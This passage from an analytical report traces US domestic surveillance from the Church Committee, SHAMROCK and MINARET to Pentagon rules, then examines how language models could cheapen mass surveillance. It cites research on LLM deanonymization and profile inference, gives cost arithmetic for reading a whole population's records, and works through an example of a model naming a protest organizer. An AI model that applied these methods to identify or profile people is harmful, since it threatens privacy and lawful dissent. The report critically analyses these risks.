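The CIA repeated this pattern in Operation CHAOS, its search for foreign influence on the antiwar movement. Its analysts concluded in 1967, 1968 and 1971 that the movement was homegrown, but Presidents Johnson and Nixon did not believe them, so the agency collected more. The agency believed it could clear a group of foreign ties only by checking every member for any contact with foreigners, and it eventually indexed 300,000 names. The Church Committee borrowed its witnesses' phrase and called this a "vacuum cleaner" approach, in which agents collected everything about a target, including lawful politics and private life. One FBI informant joined an antiwar group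 with 55 regular members and reported nearly 1,000 names in 18 months, most of them people in other organizations.

Third, the committee found that agencies relied too much on intrusive methods. They had used wiretaps and hidden microphones without warrants since the 1930s, and in the 1960s the FBI and the CIA carried out hundreds of break-ins, some to steal membership lists. Informants were the most common method. In a random sample of the FBI's domestic intelligence cases, 83 percent involved informants and only 5 percent involved electronic surveillance.

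In its covert action program, COINTELPRO, the FBI used information it had gathered to damage people. From late 1963 until Martin Luther King Jr. died in 1968, it tried to "neutralize" him as a leader. Agents hid microphones in his hotel rooms and mailed him a recording, with a note that he and his advisers took as a threat to release it unless he killed himself. In Chicago, the bureau sent the leader of a street gang an anonymous letter claiming that the Black Panthers planned to kill him, hoping he would retaliate. The committee thought any agency holding damaging information would come under pressure to use it.

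Every president from Roosevelt to Nixon accepted or asked for political intelligence. Johnson had the FBI check the names of people on the staff of his 1964 opponent, Barry Goldwater, and received reports from its electronic surveillance at that year's Democratic convention. He also had it compare senators' statements on Vietnam with the Communist Party's position. Tom Charles Huston, the White House aide who drafted a 1970 plan for more illegal surveillance, later explained to the committee that officials had moved "from the kid with a bomb to the kid with a picket sign," and then to anyone with the other candidate's bumper sticker.

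The committee's sixth finding was that agencies shared and kept information with few controls. The NSA is a good example because its purpose, foreign intelligence, was legitimate. It kept files on Americans whose names had come up in that work, often because an intercepted message mentioned them. By 1974, when the NSA destroyed the files, they covered about 75,000 people, including members of Congress. For at least 13 years, one or more CIA employees worked full-time in these files without NSA supervision, and one remembered looking up civil rights and antiwar leaders. The Church Committee had no reason to think that anyone at the NSA had misused the files, but the NSA created a risk by keeping so much information in one place and giving another agency access to it.

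Information could also gain credibility as agencies passed it on. James Ahern, a former New Haven police chief, described FBI reports that had led the government to station federal troops near his city. The reports consisted almost entirely of rumors he had already seen, many of which his department had discounted.

Finally, the Church Committee found that hardly anyone outside the agencies controlled them. It said that presidents had ordered the FBI to collect information on "subversive activities" without setting limits, and that attorneys general had encouraged wiretaps, microphones and informants without supervising them. Congress was easily deterred from investigating. When Senator Edward Long's subcommittee began to look into electronic surveillance in the mid-1960s, FBI officials gave a 90-minute briefing, then wrote a press release for Long saying that his subcommittee had done "exhaustive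 research" and was satisfied. Internal inspectors were also a weak check. Mark Felt, who headed the FBI's Inspection Division from 1964 to 1971, testified that if he had found a microphone on King, he would have asked whether the director had approved it and whether agents had followed the procedures.

### The telegrams

The NSA's telegram program, code-named SHAMROCK, began before the NSA existed. During the Second World War, military censors had access to all international messages and passed copies of foreign ones to military intelligence. The Army wanted to keep that access in peacetime. On August 18, 1945, it sent two men to New York to ask the telegraph companies for permission to photograph foreign governments' telegrams. An official at ITT refused. A vice president at Western Union agreed, unless the attorney general ruled it illegal. The two men went back to ITT and suggested that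 it would not want to be the only company holding out, and ITT's president agreed on the same condition. The president of RCA was also willing, but wanted to hear from the attorney general first.

The companies' lawyers all advised against taking part. Section 605 of the Communications Act of 1934 barred people who transmitted messages from disclosing the contents, and the executives also feared that the telegraph workers' union would find out. The executives were willing to ignore the advice if the attorney general would protect them. The Church Committee found no document showing that he did, but all three companies had joined by October 9.

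ITT and RCA got firmer promises in December 1947, when Secretary of Defense James Forrestal, speaking for Truman, assured them that the program was in the national interest and that they would not be prosecuted. He added that he could not bind his successors. In June 1948 his office asked Congress to change Section 605 so that the government could obtain foreign governments' messages lawfully. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the change in a closed session, but not unanimously, and Forrestal's representative preferred to drop it rather than have the Senate debate it in public. Forrestal's successor repeated the assurances in 1949. As far as anyone could establish, the companies never asked for them again, although Truman's administration left office in 1953 and the program ran until 1975.

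Each company handed over its messages differently. RCA gave the Army space in its New York office, where soldiers in civilian clothes picked out the foreign messages from paper tapes of the day's traffic. ITT gave the NSA its international traffic to sort and film. Western Union had its own employees run a microfilm camera, and a courier collected the film at about four in the morning. Its successor, Western Union International, seems to have given the NSA only the traffic to one foreign country. When one of its executives came across the camera in the 1960s and asked what it was for, the courier said that he was from the Defense Department and did not know.

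The companies thought the government was taking only foreign messages. The NSA never told them that it was also reading Americans' telegrams, and no company official could recall asking. In Washington, employees at RCA and ITT thought the copies were going to the FBI.

Until the early 1960s the companies' ignorance did relatively little harm, because people had to sort the messages by hand. Former NSA employees told the committee that there were too many to select by content. In 1963 RCA began storing its traffic on magnetic tape, and ITT did the same about two years later. By 1964 the NSA could run RCA's tapes through a computer and pull out any telegram that matched its selection terms, including the names of particular Americans. The companies were cooperating as before, and nobody had approved a new program.

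At first, couriers took the tapes to NSA headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland, and brought them back to New York the same day. In 1966 the CIA rented an office in lower Manhattan, disguised as a television tape business, where the NSA could copy the tapes. The CIA pulled out in 1973 because its general counsel was worried about operations inside the United States, and the NSA moved to another office. In the program's last two or three years, NSA analysts read about 150,000 telegrams a month. Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger ended the program on May 15, 1975. The NSA said that the telegrams had lost much of their value and that the risk of exposure had grown.

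SHAMROCK probably broke the NSA's own rules as well. The directive governing the agency's work excluded "unencrypted written communications," which seems to describe ordinary telegrams, but the NSA read the exclusion as covering only mail and other messages not sent electronically.

### The watch list

Other agencies supplied most of the names that the NSA searched for on the tapes and on the telephone and radio links it monitored. In the early 1960s the FBI supplied the names of Americans and firms that dealt with Cuba, and the Secret Service asked for messages that might reveal threats to the president. These requests were occasional until Yarborough's message in 1967 made them systematic. A senior NSA official later called the message "unprecedented." The next day, the NSA's director agreed to help without a formal decision by the board that normally set the agency's tasks.

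From 1967 to 1973, about 1,200 Americans and American groups were on the civil disturbance list. The FBI supplied about 950 of them and the Secret Service about 180. The CIA added about 30, the Defense Intelligence Agency added 20 people who had traveled to North Vietnam, and the military services added a few more. The NSA itself added between 50 and 75, including a writer who had published material about the agency. The list ranged from radicals to celebrities to ordinary protesters. Because the computers searched for names anywhere in a message, they also picked out messages involving people not on the list. Analysts read a correspondent's report to his magazine, invitations to speak at a rally in favor of the war, and a message that mentioned a senator's wife.

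The NSA hid these reports more carefully than most of its foreign intelligence. If both parties to a message were Americans, it left off the usual serial number, kept the report out of its regular files, removed any mention of itself and marked the text "For Background Use Only." It asked some recipients to return or destroy their copies within two weeks. In July 1969 it gave the program a charter and the code name MINARET, and extended this treatment to any message to, from or about an American on the list. According to the charter, an important aim was to restrict knowledge that the NSA was collecting such information at all. The NSA said it had to protect its sources. The Church Committee accepted that as one motive but concluded that the agency was also hiding work it knew was outside its mission. That conclusion is probably right, since the NSA's deputy director testified that he thought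 intercepting messages between Americans was outside the agency's mission.

This surveillance produced about 2,000 reports, a tenth of them from messages between two Americans. The committee found no evidence of significant foreign support for or control of the protest movements. Most of the messages were personal or concerned publicly announced rallies.

A separate list covered drugs. In 1970 the Bureau of Narcotics and Dangerous Drugs suspected that dealers were arranging sales to South America from public telephones in New York, including one in Grand Central Station, but thought it could not legally tap them. The NSA could instead listen on the international circuits. It eventually monitored 19 of them, which carried calls from all over the country, to pick out the calls of 450 Americans. The NSA did not want to give the names to the young soldiers at its listening station, so it asked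 the CIA to lend its own operators. Within months, the CIA's general counsel concluded that the work was law enforcement and possibly illegal, and the CIA withdrew. The NSA stopped in June 1973 and destroyed its records of the program that summer, although it normally kept such material for at least five years.

The civil disturbance list ended in autumn 1973, partly because of two court cases. In June 1972, in the Keith case, the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to wiretap domestic groups, even for national security. The following year, defendants in a criminal case turned out to have been on the watch list, and the government moved to drop the prosecution rather than explain how it had intercepted their messages. Attorney General Elliot Richardson then told the NSA that the list was of questionable legality and ordered it to stop passing reports based on the list to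 the FBI and the Secret Service.

The FBI's director, Clarence Kelley, argued that the NSA's collection was not electronic surveillance of anyone in particular, because the NSA did not know whose messages it would recover. The committee found this argument hard to defend because the FBI had supplied the names. The NSA maintained that it had collected Americans' messages as an "incidental and unintended act." Collection is usually called incidental when the government was targeting someone else, but the NSA had been searching for these Americans by name.

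### What Congress did with the recommendations

The committee made 96 recommendations on domestic surveillance and wanted most of the important ones written into law. It did not believe that exposing the surveillance would be enough to keep it from happening again. The NSA had ended its watch list voluntarily, no statute prohibited the list, and a president could have ordered it restarted.

| What the committee wanted | What happened | Form |
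|---|---|---|
| Court warrants for electronic surveillance of Americans | FISA, in 1978, covered part of this | Law |
| A permanent Senate committee to oversee intelligence | The Senate created one in May 1976, and the House followed in 1977 | Resolution of each chamber |
| Limits on what foreign intelligence agencies collect about Americans | Presidents Ford, Carter and Reagan issued orders in 1976, 1978 and 1981 | Executive order |
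| Limits on FBI investigations of political groups | Attorney General Edward Levi issued guidelines in 1976 | Justice Department rule |
| A law keeping the military out of domestic security investigations | The Defense Department kept its own restrictions | Never enacted |
| A charter defining what the NSA may do | Senators introduced bills, but none passed | Never enacted |

Ford and Levi acted shortly before the committee published its report, which made legislation look less urgent. But later administrations could change their rules. Reagan's Executive Order 12333 was the third intelligence order in under six years, and later attorneys general loosened Levi's guidelines.

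The committee proposed letting the Defense Department investigate its own personnel, protect its property, and make limited inquiries about civilians once a president had sent troops into a disorder. The proposal, which Congress never voted on, would have settled the argument over Detroit by ruling out the continuous collection that the Army had defended as prudent preparation.

The charters failed more slowly. In the late 1970s, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the Church Committee's permanent successor, reported that it was still working with the executive branch "toward a consensus" on a charter. A long bill in 1978 and a shorter one in 1980 both failed. By then Iran had taken American diplomats hostage and the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan, and there was little support for new restrictions on spies.

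### The dissenters

Tower, Howard Baker of Tennessee and Goldwater, all Republicans, wrote separately. Tower and Goldwater did not sign the report. They jointly objected that some of the remedies would unduly restrict legitimate intelligence work, and they preferred the reforms Ford had already announced, but they did not deny that the abuses had happened. Tower had also opposed public hearings on the NSA because he thought the public's right to know sometimes had to give way to its security.

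The committee's own evidence gives the first objection some weight. Informants had uncovered a plan to ambush police officers and another to dynamite two city blocks, and the FBI attributed 89 bombings in 1975 to terrorists, up from 24 two years earlier. The majority accepted that the country needed domestic intelligence, and its proposals would have allowed investigations of people likely to commit violence soon. It objected to the broad programs, which had produced few results. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, estimated that 1.3 percent of 17,528 FBI domestic intelligence investigations of individuals in 1974 led to a conviction. The FBI learned of activity in advance in about 2 percent of them, and that activity was mostly speeches, meetings and demonstrations. The FBI replied that the sample unfairly left out investigations of groups. The auditors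 had also looked at some of those and found that the FBI generally had no warning of violence there either.

Tower's objection to publicity is harder to accept. Senator Philip Hart of Michigan, a Democrat on the committee, admitted that members of his family had told him for years what the FBI was doing, and that he had assured them they were wrong. Secrecy had kept even a senator from finding out. The NSA also listed fear of exposure among its reasons for ending both SHAMROCK and the watch list.

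## What does AI change about watching a population?

The Army kept files on about 100,000 people in a country of some 200 million. The number stayed that low because nobody had time to make more files, not because of any law. Estimates of the number of agents range from the Intelligence Command's 1,200 to the 1,500 given in Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. Agents had to write up each meeting, and other people had to code and read the reports. Even the NSA, which used computers to pick out telegrams, needed analysts to read about 150,000 of them a month.

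Data about people became easy to collect before it became easy to analyze. Phones, apps and card payments now record where people go and what they buy, and agencies can purchase much of this data. In *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), one expert says the limit on surveillance has moved from collection to analysis. The NSA also has trouble analyzing what it intercepts. "Volume has always been a problem," David Imbordino, the head of its cybersecurity directorate, told a conference in September 2026, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026). He expected AI tools to greatly speed up analysts' work on material that now takes them days or weeks.

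### What reading everyone's records would cost

Suppose an agency held 50,000 tokens of text on each of the 340 million people in the United States. A token is the unit of text a large language model (LLM) processes and averages about three-quarters of an English word, so each file would be about 37,500 words, the length of a short novel. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need two and a half hours per file. Reading them all would take 850 million hours, or a year of full-time work for 425,000 people.

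For an LLM the sum is:

340 million people × 50,000 tokens = 17 trillion tokens

Developers charge by the million tokens, and prices differ widely between models and change within months, so two round figures are safer than one exact one. Reading everything once would cost $1.7 million at $0.10 per million tokens, or $17 million at $1. The lower total is less than the Army spent on its war room under the Pentagon in 1969, even before adjusting for inflation. Files of this length on the Army's 100,000 people would cost between $500 and $5,000 to read. A month of the NSA's telegrams, 150,000 at 100 words each, would cost between $2 and $20.

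The sum leaves a lot out. The agency would have to get the records first, and much of what companies sell is location points and transactions, not prose. Developers usually charge more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads. One reading would not be enough, because new records arrive and analysts think of new questions. A reading every month would cost between $20 million and $204 million a year. The agency would also have to pay for secure computers, and for staff to work out which of several people with the same name a record belongs to.

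*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) measured a much higher price of between $1 and $4 per person for software that searched the web to work out who someone was. Doing that for everyone in the country would cost between $340 million and $1.4 billion. A government could pay this, whereas it could hardly hire 425,000 readers without anyone noticing. The cost of reading probably no longer protects anyone, and the limits on an agency now are getting the records and checking the answers.

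### What language models add to older software

Older software joins records that share an identifier. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), for instance, has used FALCON-SA, a tool from the data company Palantir, to link government and commercial databases. In the example of the nurse at the library, such a tool could connect the license plate to the donor list through the name on the vehicle registration. But someone first has to sort the material into categories such as name and phone number. The Army's analysts did this by hand, and afterward they could ask only questions that their code book covered.

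An LLM can extract facts directly from reports, transcripts and posts, and it can link records that share no identifier. Suppose the nurse posts on a housing forum under an invented name and mentions night shifts, a landlord's habits and a bus route. The older software can't link the post to other records without a shared identifier, but an LLM can compare the details and judge that the same person is behind both.

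Just Security cites studies in which models accurately inferred people's politics and demographics from text that did not state them. An analyst could therefore start with a trait and search for the people who have it, for example by asking a model who in a set of messages is likely to attend a protest against ICE. Because the model matches on meaning, it could return someone whose messages never contain the word "protest." Analysts at Fort Monroe also graded people as leaders and militants, but one person at a time, from whatever agents happened to send in.

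### How well the software identifies people

Researchers have known for decades that a few facts can identify someone. Latanya Sweeney showed that zip code, birth date and gender could single out 87 percent of Americans. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb. These methods needed structured data, and an investigator needed hours to identify the author of ordinary posts. Lermen and colleagues tested whether LLMs had changed these limits.

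Such a test needs people whose identity is already known, so the researchers found 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They had an LLM remove names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave what was left to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named the right person in 226 cases and the wrong one in 25, and gave no answer in the rest.

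In the other large tests, the software had to find a person's second profile in a fixed pool. For two of these, the researchers split each Reddit user's posts in half and treated the halves as separate accounts. The software summarized the profiles, made a shortlist of similar ones, and had a stronger model either choose a match or decline to answer. The table shows the share of people it matched correctly and the share of its guesses that were right.

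| Test | People | Pool | Matched correctly | Guesses that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News profile to a real name | 338 | Open web | 67% | 90% |
| Redacted interview to a real name | 33 | Open web | 27% | 82% |
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | 987 | About 89,000 | 45% | 99% |
| Reddit posts about films, split by forum | 9,781 | 9,781 | 2.8% | 99% |
| Reddit history, split by date | 5,000 | 10,000 | About 33% | 99% |

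An adaptation of the Netflix method matched 0.1 percent of the LinkedIn profiles at the same precision. But the people in that test had made the link public themselves, and they may have been careless in other ways. Two halves of one account are also more alike than a main account and a secret one. The researchers acknowledge both problems and think the figures may overstate how many people the software would identify in practice.

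The test closest to a real case used interviews with 125 scientists, which Anthropic, an AI company, had published after redacting them to protect the participants. The agent tried to identify 33 who had described their past research and apparently succeeded with nine. The researchers had no answer key, so they had to judge the matches by hand.

The results also depend on how much a person has written and how many others are in the pool. In the film test, with 90 percent of guesses right, the software matched 3 percent of people who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more. With the LinkedIn profiles, again with 90 percent of guesses right, it matched 68 percent of people in a pool of 1,000 and 55 percent in a pool of 89,000. The researchers project about 27 percent for a pool of 100 million, but this is little more than a guess because that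 pool is about a thousand times larger than any they tried. Other kinds of text may be harder. In an earlier test they describe, models identified many people from Wikipedia pages but struggled with anonymized court decisions. Newer models may do better, since the main ones in their tests, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, are no longer the best available.

In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) used a system running on GPT-4 to infer personal attributes from the posts of about 95 Reddit users. It inferred an average of 86 attributes per user, some about family matters and personal experiences, and scored its confidence in each. Human readers agreed with 85 percent of the inferences with the lowest confidence score and all of those with the top two scores. The readers were judging from the posts, so their agreement shows that the inferences were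 reasonable, not that they were true. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey that Du also led, adds that some earlier studies used clean text written to contain personal details, while most of what people post is noise.

The software doesn't need to notice anything a skilled investigator would miss. Lermen and colleagues say that the clues are the same but the cost of following them has changed.

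### False alarms

An investigator can check a match between two accounts. Finding people who are planning violence is much harder, mainly because there are so few of them.

If 1,000 of the country's 340 million people were plotting an attack, a test that flagged 99 percent of plotters and cleared 99 percent of everyone else would flag 990 plotters and about 3.4 million other people. Only about one flagged person in 3,400 would be a plotter. The FBI's domestic intelligence investigations of individuals in 1974 seldom led to a conviction, but they did so more than 40 times as often as a flag would turn out to be correct.

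Analysts would then have to examine the 3.4 million people flagged. At ten minutes each, about 280 analysts could do it in a year, but ten minutes is not enough to establish that a stranger isn't planning an attack. At a week each, it would take 68,000 analysts. The agency would have to use the labor that the software saved on reading to check these people, or skip the checks.

A second test whose errors were independent of the first's would leave 980 plotters and 34,000 innocent people flagged, and a third would leave 970 and 340. But tests that use the same records tend to make the same mistakes. All three will probably flag someone who writes furious posts about landlords. The innocent people most likely to be flagged are those whose lawful speech sounds most like a plotter's.

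An agency could also set the test to flag only the clearest cases and accept that it will miss most plotters. Suppose the test caught 250 of the 1,000. For half of the flagged people to be real plotters, it could wrongly flag only 250 others, or about one innocent person in 1.4 million. Lermen and colleagues took this approach to identifying people by letting their software give no answer. They calculated that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, the software could find 9 percent of the matches with 90 percent of its guesses right. That would require it to wrongly name only about one in a million of the people without a match. They had tested it on 5,000 such people, too few to measure an error rate that low, and the plotters in this example are 34 times rarer than those matches.

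Any agency would have trouble showing that its test was 99 percent accurate. If software flags someone who never attacks anyone, the flag may have been wrong, or the person may have abandoned a planned attack. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* makes this point and concludes that nobody has a complete set of true answers for checking predictions about people.

An agency can't rely on a model's own confidence to judge how often the model is right. OpenAI warned that its 2023 model "can be confidently wrong in its predictions," and in a study of five LLMs that Just Security cites, the models overestimated their chance of being right by between 20 and 60 percent. Du and colleagues found that more confident inferences were more often right, but a model's confidence can rank its answers usefully and still be too high throughout. An agency could correct for that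 by testing the model on cases with known answers, but it has very few such cases for future violence.

Analysts may also defer to the software, because people tend to treat a machine's output as correct unless something is obviously wrong, which is known as automation bias. An analyst who ignores a flag that turns out to be real will probably get more blame than one who acts on a false one. The clearest examples come from face recognition, a different technology from LLMs. Lee and Ramsden (2026), in *From Battlefields to Beat Cops*, list people whom police wrongly arrested after software matched their faces, including a Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail over a bank fraud committed 1,200 miles away. In each case an officer could have checked the match against other evidence. Lee and Ramsden expect LLMs to make such checks harder, because a model can write a fluent explanation of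 why someone deserves attention, which a reviewing officer may find persuasive.

### Could software mean that people read less?

Better software could also protect people by reducing the number of messages analysts open when they have to go through a collection anyway. NSA analysts read 150,000 telegrams each month, nearly all of them presumably of no interest. A filter that was right 99 percent of the time would have left about 1,500 of the uninteresting ones for analysts to read, and they might never have seen the message that mentioned a senator's wife.

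Software can also record every search, who made it, and when. Such a record would have shown what CIA employees looked up when they worked unsupervised in the NSA's files on Americans. The ACLU of Florida says the NSA now uses AI to monitor its own analysts. ExecutiveGov reported that the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August 2026 that using the models "will always require that human to double-, triple-check" that the agency is complying with the law.

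The filter argument is right when the amount of material is fixed, as with tips to a police hotline, which someone has to read anyway. It fails when the material is collected because AI can read it. Nobody would have examined 340 million people by hand, so a test that sends 3.4 million innocent people to analysts exposes them to scrutiny they would otherwise have escaped. Kosiba's promise has a similar problem, because a person can check a model's answer about one target but not why it passed over millions of others.

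Many search rules assume that an analyst types in a name or an email address. Just Security points out that an analyst can ask a model who is organizing a protest without naming anyone, and the model may still identify a particular American. A log of the question alone would not show whose records were searched, but an agency could require its software to log every record it consulted. Someone outside the team would then have to read the log, and the ACLU of Florida says that little is public about how the NSA uses AI.

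### What agencies are known to do

Most of the public evidence comes from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), a civilian department that includes ICE and must publish a yearly list of its AI uses. Its January 2026 list had more than 200 active uses, nearly 37 percent more than in July 2025, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counted 35 law enforcement uses that DHS rated "high impact," meaning their output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect someone's rights or safety.

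In two entries, LLMs or similar systems work on records about individuals. In DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, a model summarizes tips the public submits online so that staff can find urgent ones sooner. In DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, a Palantir tool called ELITE extracts addresses from arrest records and warrants. These tasks are clerical and far from searching the country for dissenters, but they can still have serious consequences. DHS decided that ELITE was not high impact because it produces only addresses. That reasoning is hard to accept because officers use the addresses to find people to arrest. Decisions of this kind exempted 46 uses from the stricter rules.

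The safeguards were also late or missing. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) reports that the government never published the legally required privacy assessment for ELITE, and that new employees could use ELITE before passing background checks. ICE agents had been using Mobile Fortify, an app that compares faces and fingerprints with government records, since May 2025. In January 2026, ICE had still not finished assessing the app's effects or given people a way to contest a result.

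Monitoring of political speech is less well documented. *ICE Just Spent Millions on a Social Media Surveillance AI Program* (Schwenk, 2025) reports that ICE bought software from Zignal Labs, whose users also include the Pentagon. The *Christian Science Monitor* and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, later obtained documents in which ICE planned to watch "all social media activities" in real time. *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly* (Wilkins, 2026) summarizes their findings, including that the government looked for contractors to write daily reports on "negative references to ICE." The documents do not establish whether ICE got the monitoring it wanted. ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, told Congress in February 2026 that "there is no database for protesters." OPB's *ICE denies having a protester database* (2026) describes a later ICE letter to Congress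 as more nuanced than that denial.

In March 2025, Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to search student visa holders' social media for sympathy with Hamas, under a program called "Catch and Revoke." Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported State Department plans to use AI to revoke visas of students* records the announcement. The exhibits in Knight First Amendment Institute's *Trial Evidence Reveals Concerted Effort to Deport Noncitizens for Their Political Speech* include a diplomatic cable with that name. This confirms that the program existed, but the cable's title refers only to the timely processing of visa messages. In UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), three unions allege that the government uses AI to watch what noncitizens say online and punishes views it dislikes. They also allege that noncitizens have deleted their accounts and that union members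 have hesitated to attend organizing events. These are allegations, not court findings.

The military's uses of AI are harder to see. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks. The Spokesman-Review, citing *The New York Times*, reported that Anthropic had agreed to let the NSA use its technology on material collected under FISA, which includes some Americans' communications with foreigners. The company refused a request to let its technology be used to collect and analyze bulk commercial data on Americans, and the Pentagon ended the relationship.

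There is no public evidence that the military has run an LLM over records on the whole population, or that another company has taken on the work Anthropic refused. The fear rests on the request to Anthropic, on what the technology can do, and on what the Army did when it had only punch cards. Pentagon officials reply that the law and their own policies already forbid mass surveillance of Americans. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI, told Axios in *AI's mass surveillance problem* that the department has enough AI policy to avoid a vacuum, and that the dispute with Anthropic was mostly about personalities and politics. That policy consists largely of rules the department wrote for itself and can rewrite.

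## Do the military's own rules hold?

Early in 1969 the Army's civilian lawyers tried to get the Army out of domestic intelligence through a government-wide plan for civil disturbances. Their draft assigned information collection to the FBI and cited the tradition of keeping soldiers out of civilian affairs. The Justice Department cut that passage, and President Nixon approved the plan without it. The Army issued its own limits only after Pyle's article. Ervin thought the first of them, a letter to commanders in June 1970, had so many "exceptions, qualifications, and lack of criteria" that he wondered how much it would change. A stricter letter followed in December. According to *Reflections on the Senate Investigation of Army Surveillance* (Baskir, 1974), an account by the chief counsel of Ervin's subcommittee, the Army simultaneously issued a classified amendment that changed the December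 letter in important respects, so anyone who read only the public version would have misunderstood the rule.

### Directive 5200.27

The Defense Department issued the restrictions in Directive 5200.27 on March 1, 1971. The version now on its website, the Department of Defense's *Acquisition of Information Concerning Persons and Organizations* (1980), bars any part of the department from collecting, reporting, processing or storing information on people or groups outside the department unless the information is essential to one of three missions: protecting the department's people and property, vetting people for jobs and clearances, and helping civil authorities in a disturbance. The last applies only when there is a distinct threat of a disturbance that state and local police could not handle.

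Officials may never acquire information about someone solely because that person lawfully opposes government policy, and they may not put elected officials or candidates under surveillance. An authorized official can approve exceptions to most of the other prohibitions.

| Activity inside the United States | Who can approve it |
|---|---|
| Collecting information for a civil disturbance | The secretary or under secretary of the Army |
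| Infiltrating a civilian group | A deputy under secretary of defense, after coordinating with the FBI |
| Sending personnel to a meeting or demonstration to gather information | The secretary or under secretary of the service, or a local commander if the threat is immediate |
| Keeping a computer data bank on civilians | A deputy under secretary of defense |
| Keeping information for more than 90 days | A deputy under secretary of defense, unless a law requires it |

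Under these rules, the Army could not have sent an agent to the Philadelphia church meeting of March 1968 without approval from its top leadership, and it would have had to destroy the agent's report by mid-June. Other targets of the 1960s might still have qualified for surveillance. The protection mission covers attempts to undermine soldiers' loyalty or morale by actively encouraging them to disobey orders, and an officer could have argued that this described *The Bond*, an underground newspaper whose subscribers appeared in the files at Fort Holabird.

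### The bill that would have made it law

Ervin wanted a statute because the department could repeal its own directive. His staff had heard that senior intelligence officers considered the investigation a passing "flap," after which they could start again. But the staff worried that a defeated bill would look like permission. Ervin's first bill, in 1972, died in the Armed Services Committee. He worded the second, S. 2318, so that it would go to his own Judiciary Committee, and introduced it in August 1973 with 37 cosponsors, about a third of them Republicans.

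S. 2318 would have made it a crime to use the armed forces to investigate civilians' beliefs, associations or political activities, or to keep records on them, with four narrow exceptions. It would also have let people who had been watched sue, which the Supreme Court had prevented in Laird v. Tatum.

At hearings in April 1974, the officials who had been responsible for the program supported the bill's purpose. They included Robert Jordan, the Army's former general counsel, and David McGiffert, who had tried to restrict covert operations in 1969. Colonel John Downie, the senior intelligence officer in charge of the surveillance, had wanted to testify in 1971, but his civilian superiors stopped him. He and the others now described the surveillance as wrong and a waste of time.

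Only the Defense Department testified against the bill. It argued that the bill was unnecessary because the abuses had ended and new rules would keep them from recurring. It also said that the bill would interfere with authorized work and that its drafting problems could not be solved. David Cooke, a deputy assistant secretary, suggested that a ban on "maintaining and recording" such information might violate the military's own First Amendment rights. The drafting objection had some merit, since a base press office that clips newspapers is keeping records on political activity. But a fifth exception could have covered press offices, and the department turned down offers to write the final bill jointly. Baskir thought the department's real reason for opposing the bill was that agencies dislike having Congress turn even their own policies into law.

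By mid-October, senators acting for the department were holding up the bill in the Judiciary Committee. It never passed, and Ervin retired at the end of that Congress.

### Two rulebooks

In the 1980 version of the directive, the department exempted its intelligence components, such as the NSA and the Army's counterintelligence units. The department had adopted the general ban because of what counterintelligence agents did, but the ban no longer applied to them. The exempted components follow separate procedures, which the attorney general must approve.

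Peterson gives an example of the confusion this caused. A commander hears that protesters will gather outside the gate next week, and tells both the head of the military police and the base intelligence officer to find out everything they can. The two work under different regulations with different terms. Peterson concludes that a commander who tried to follow the Army's guidance could still unknowingly break the Privacy Act.

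The intelligence rules are now based on Executive Order 12333. Under the order, agencies may collect information about U.S. persons only in certain categories, including foreign intelligence, counterintelligence, threats to someone's safety, and publicly available information. They may not collect foreign intelligence to learn about Americans' domestic activities.

The limits are much looser abroad. No court supervises collection under the order. Just Security explains that agencies may collect in bulk, without any target, "when necessary due to technical or operational considerations." Under its SOMALGET program, the NSA recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept them for 30 days. Many Americans vacation there, and their calls would have counted as incidental collection.

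The department turns the order into working rules in its Manual 5240.01, last rewritten in 2016. Under the previous version, from 1982, electronic data counted as "collected" only after someone had processed it into intelligible form, so an agency could hold a recording for years before most of the protections applied. Since 2016, information has counted as collected when a component receives it, as U.S. Indo-Pacific Command explained at the time. This was an improvement because the time limits now start when the data arrives.

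A component generally has five years to decide whether it may keep information about a U.S. person. It has 25 years if it picked up the information incidentally while targeting someone abroad, although a 2014 law sets a five-year limit for most intercepted communications. It can keep information permanently if the information fits a permitted category and the component reasonably believes an authorized mission requires it.

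The manual defines publicly available information broadly enough to include whatever the public can buy, whatever a casual observer could see or hear, and whatever people say at a meeting open to the public. The Philadelphia church meeting would qualify, and so would a data broker's file on every phone in Pennsylvania. The main protections left are that the component needs an authorized mission and may not collect information solely to monitor activity protected by the First Amendment. The word "solely" makes the second protection weak, since the Army of the 1960s would have said it was also preparing for riots.

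### Asking a model about records already held

Suppose an Army intelligence unit has bought two years of phone location data from a broker and also holds intercepted foreign messages that include replies from some Americans. Activists plan to block a port that the Army uses to ship weapons. An analyst asks an LLM who is likely to be organizing the protest. The model connects a phone that was at four planning meetings with a message about a cousin's strike in Rotterdam, and names a crane operator as a likely organizer.

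The unit finished collecting these records when it received them. The crane operator's role in the protest is new information about a U.S. person, but the unit did not receive it from anyone, so the manual's definition of collection doesn't seem to apply. All the underlying records are less than five years old, so the unit may still keep them.

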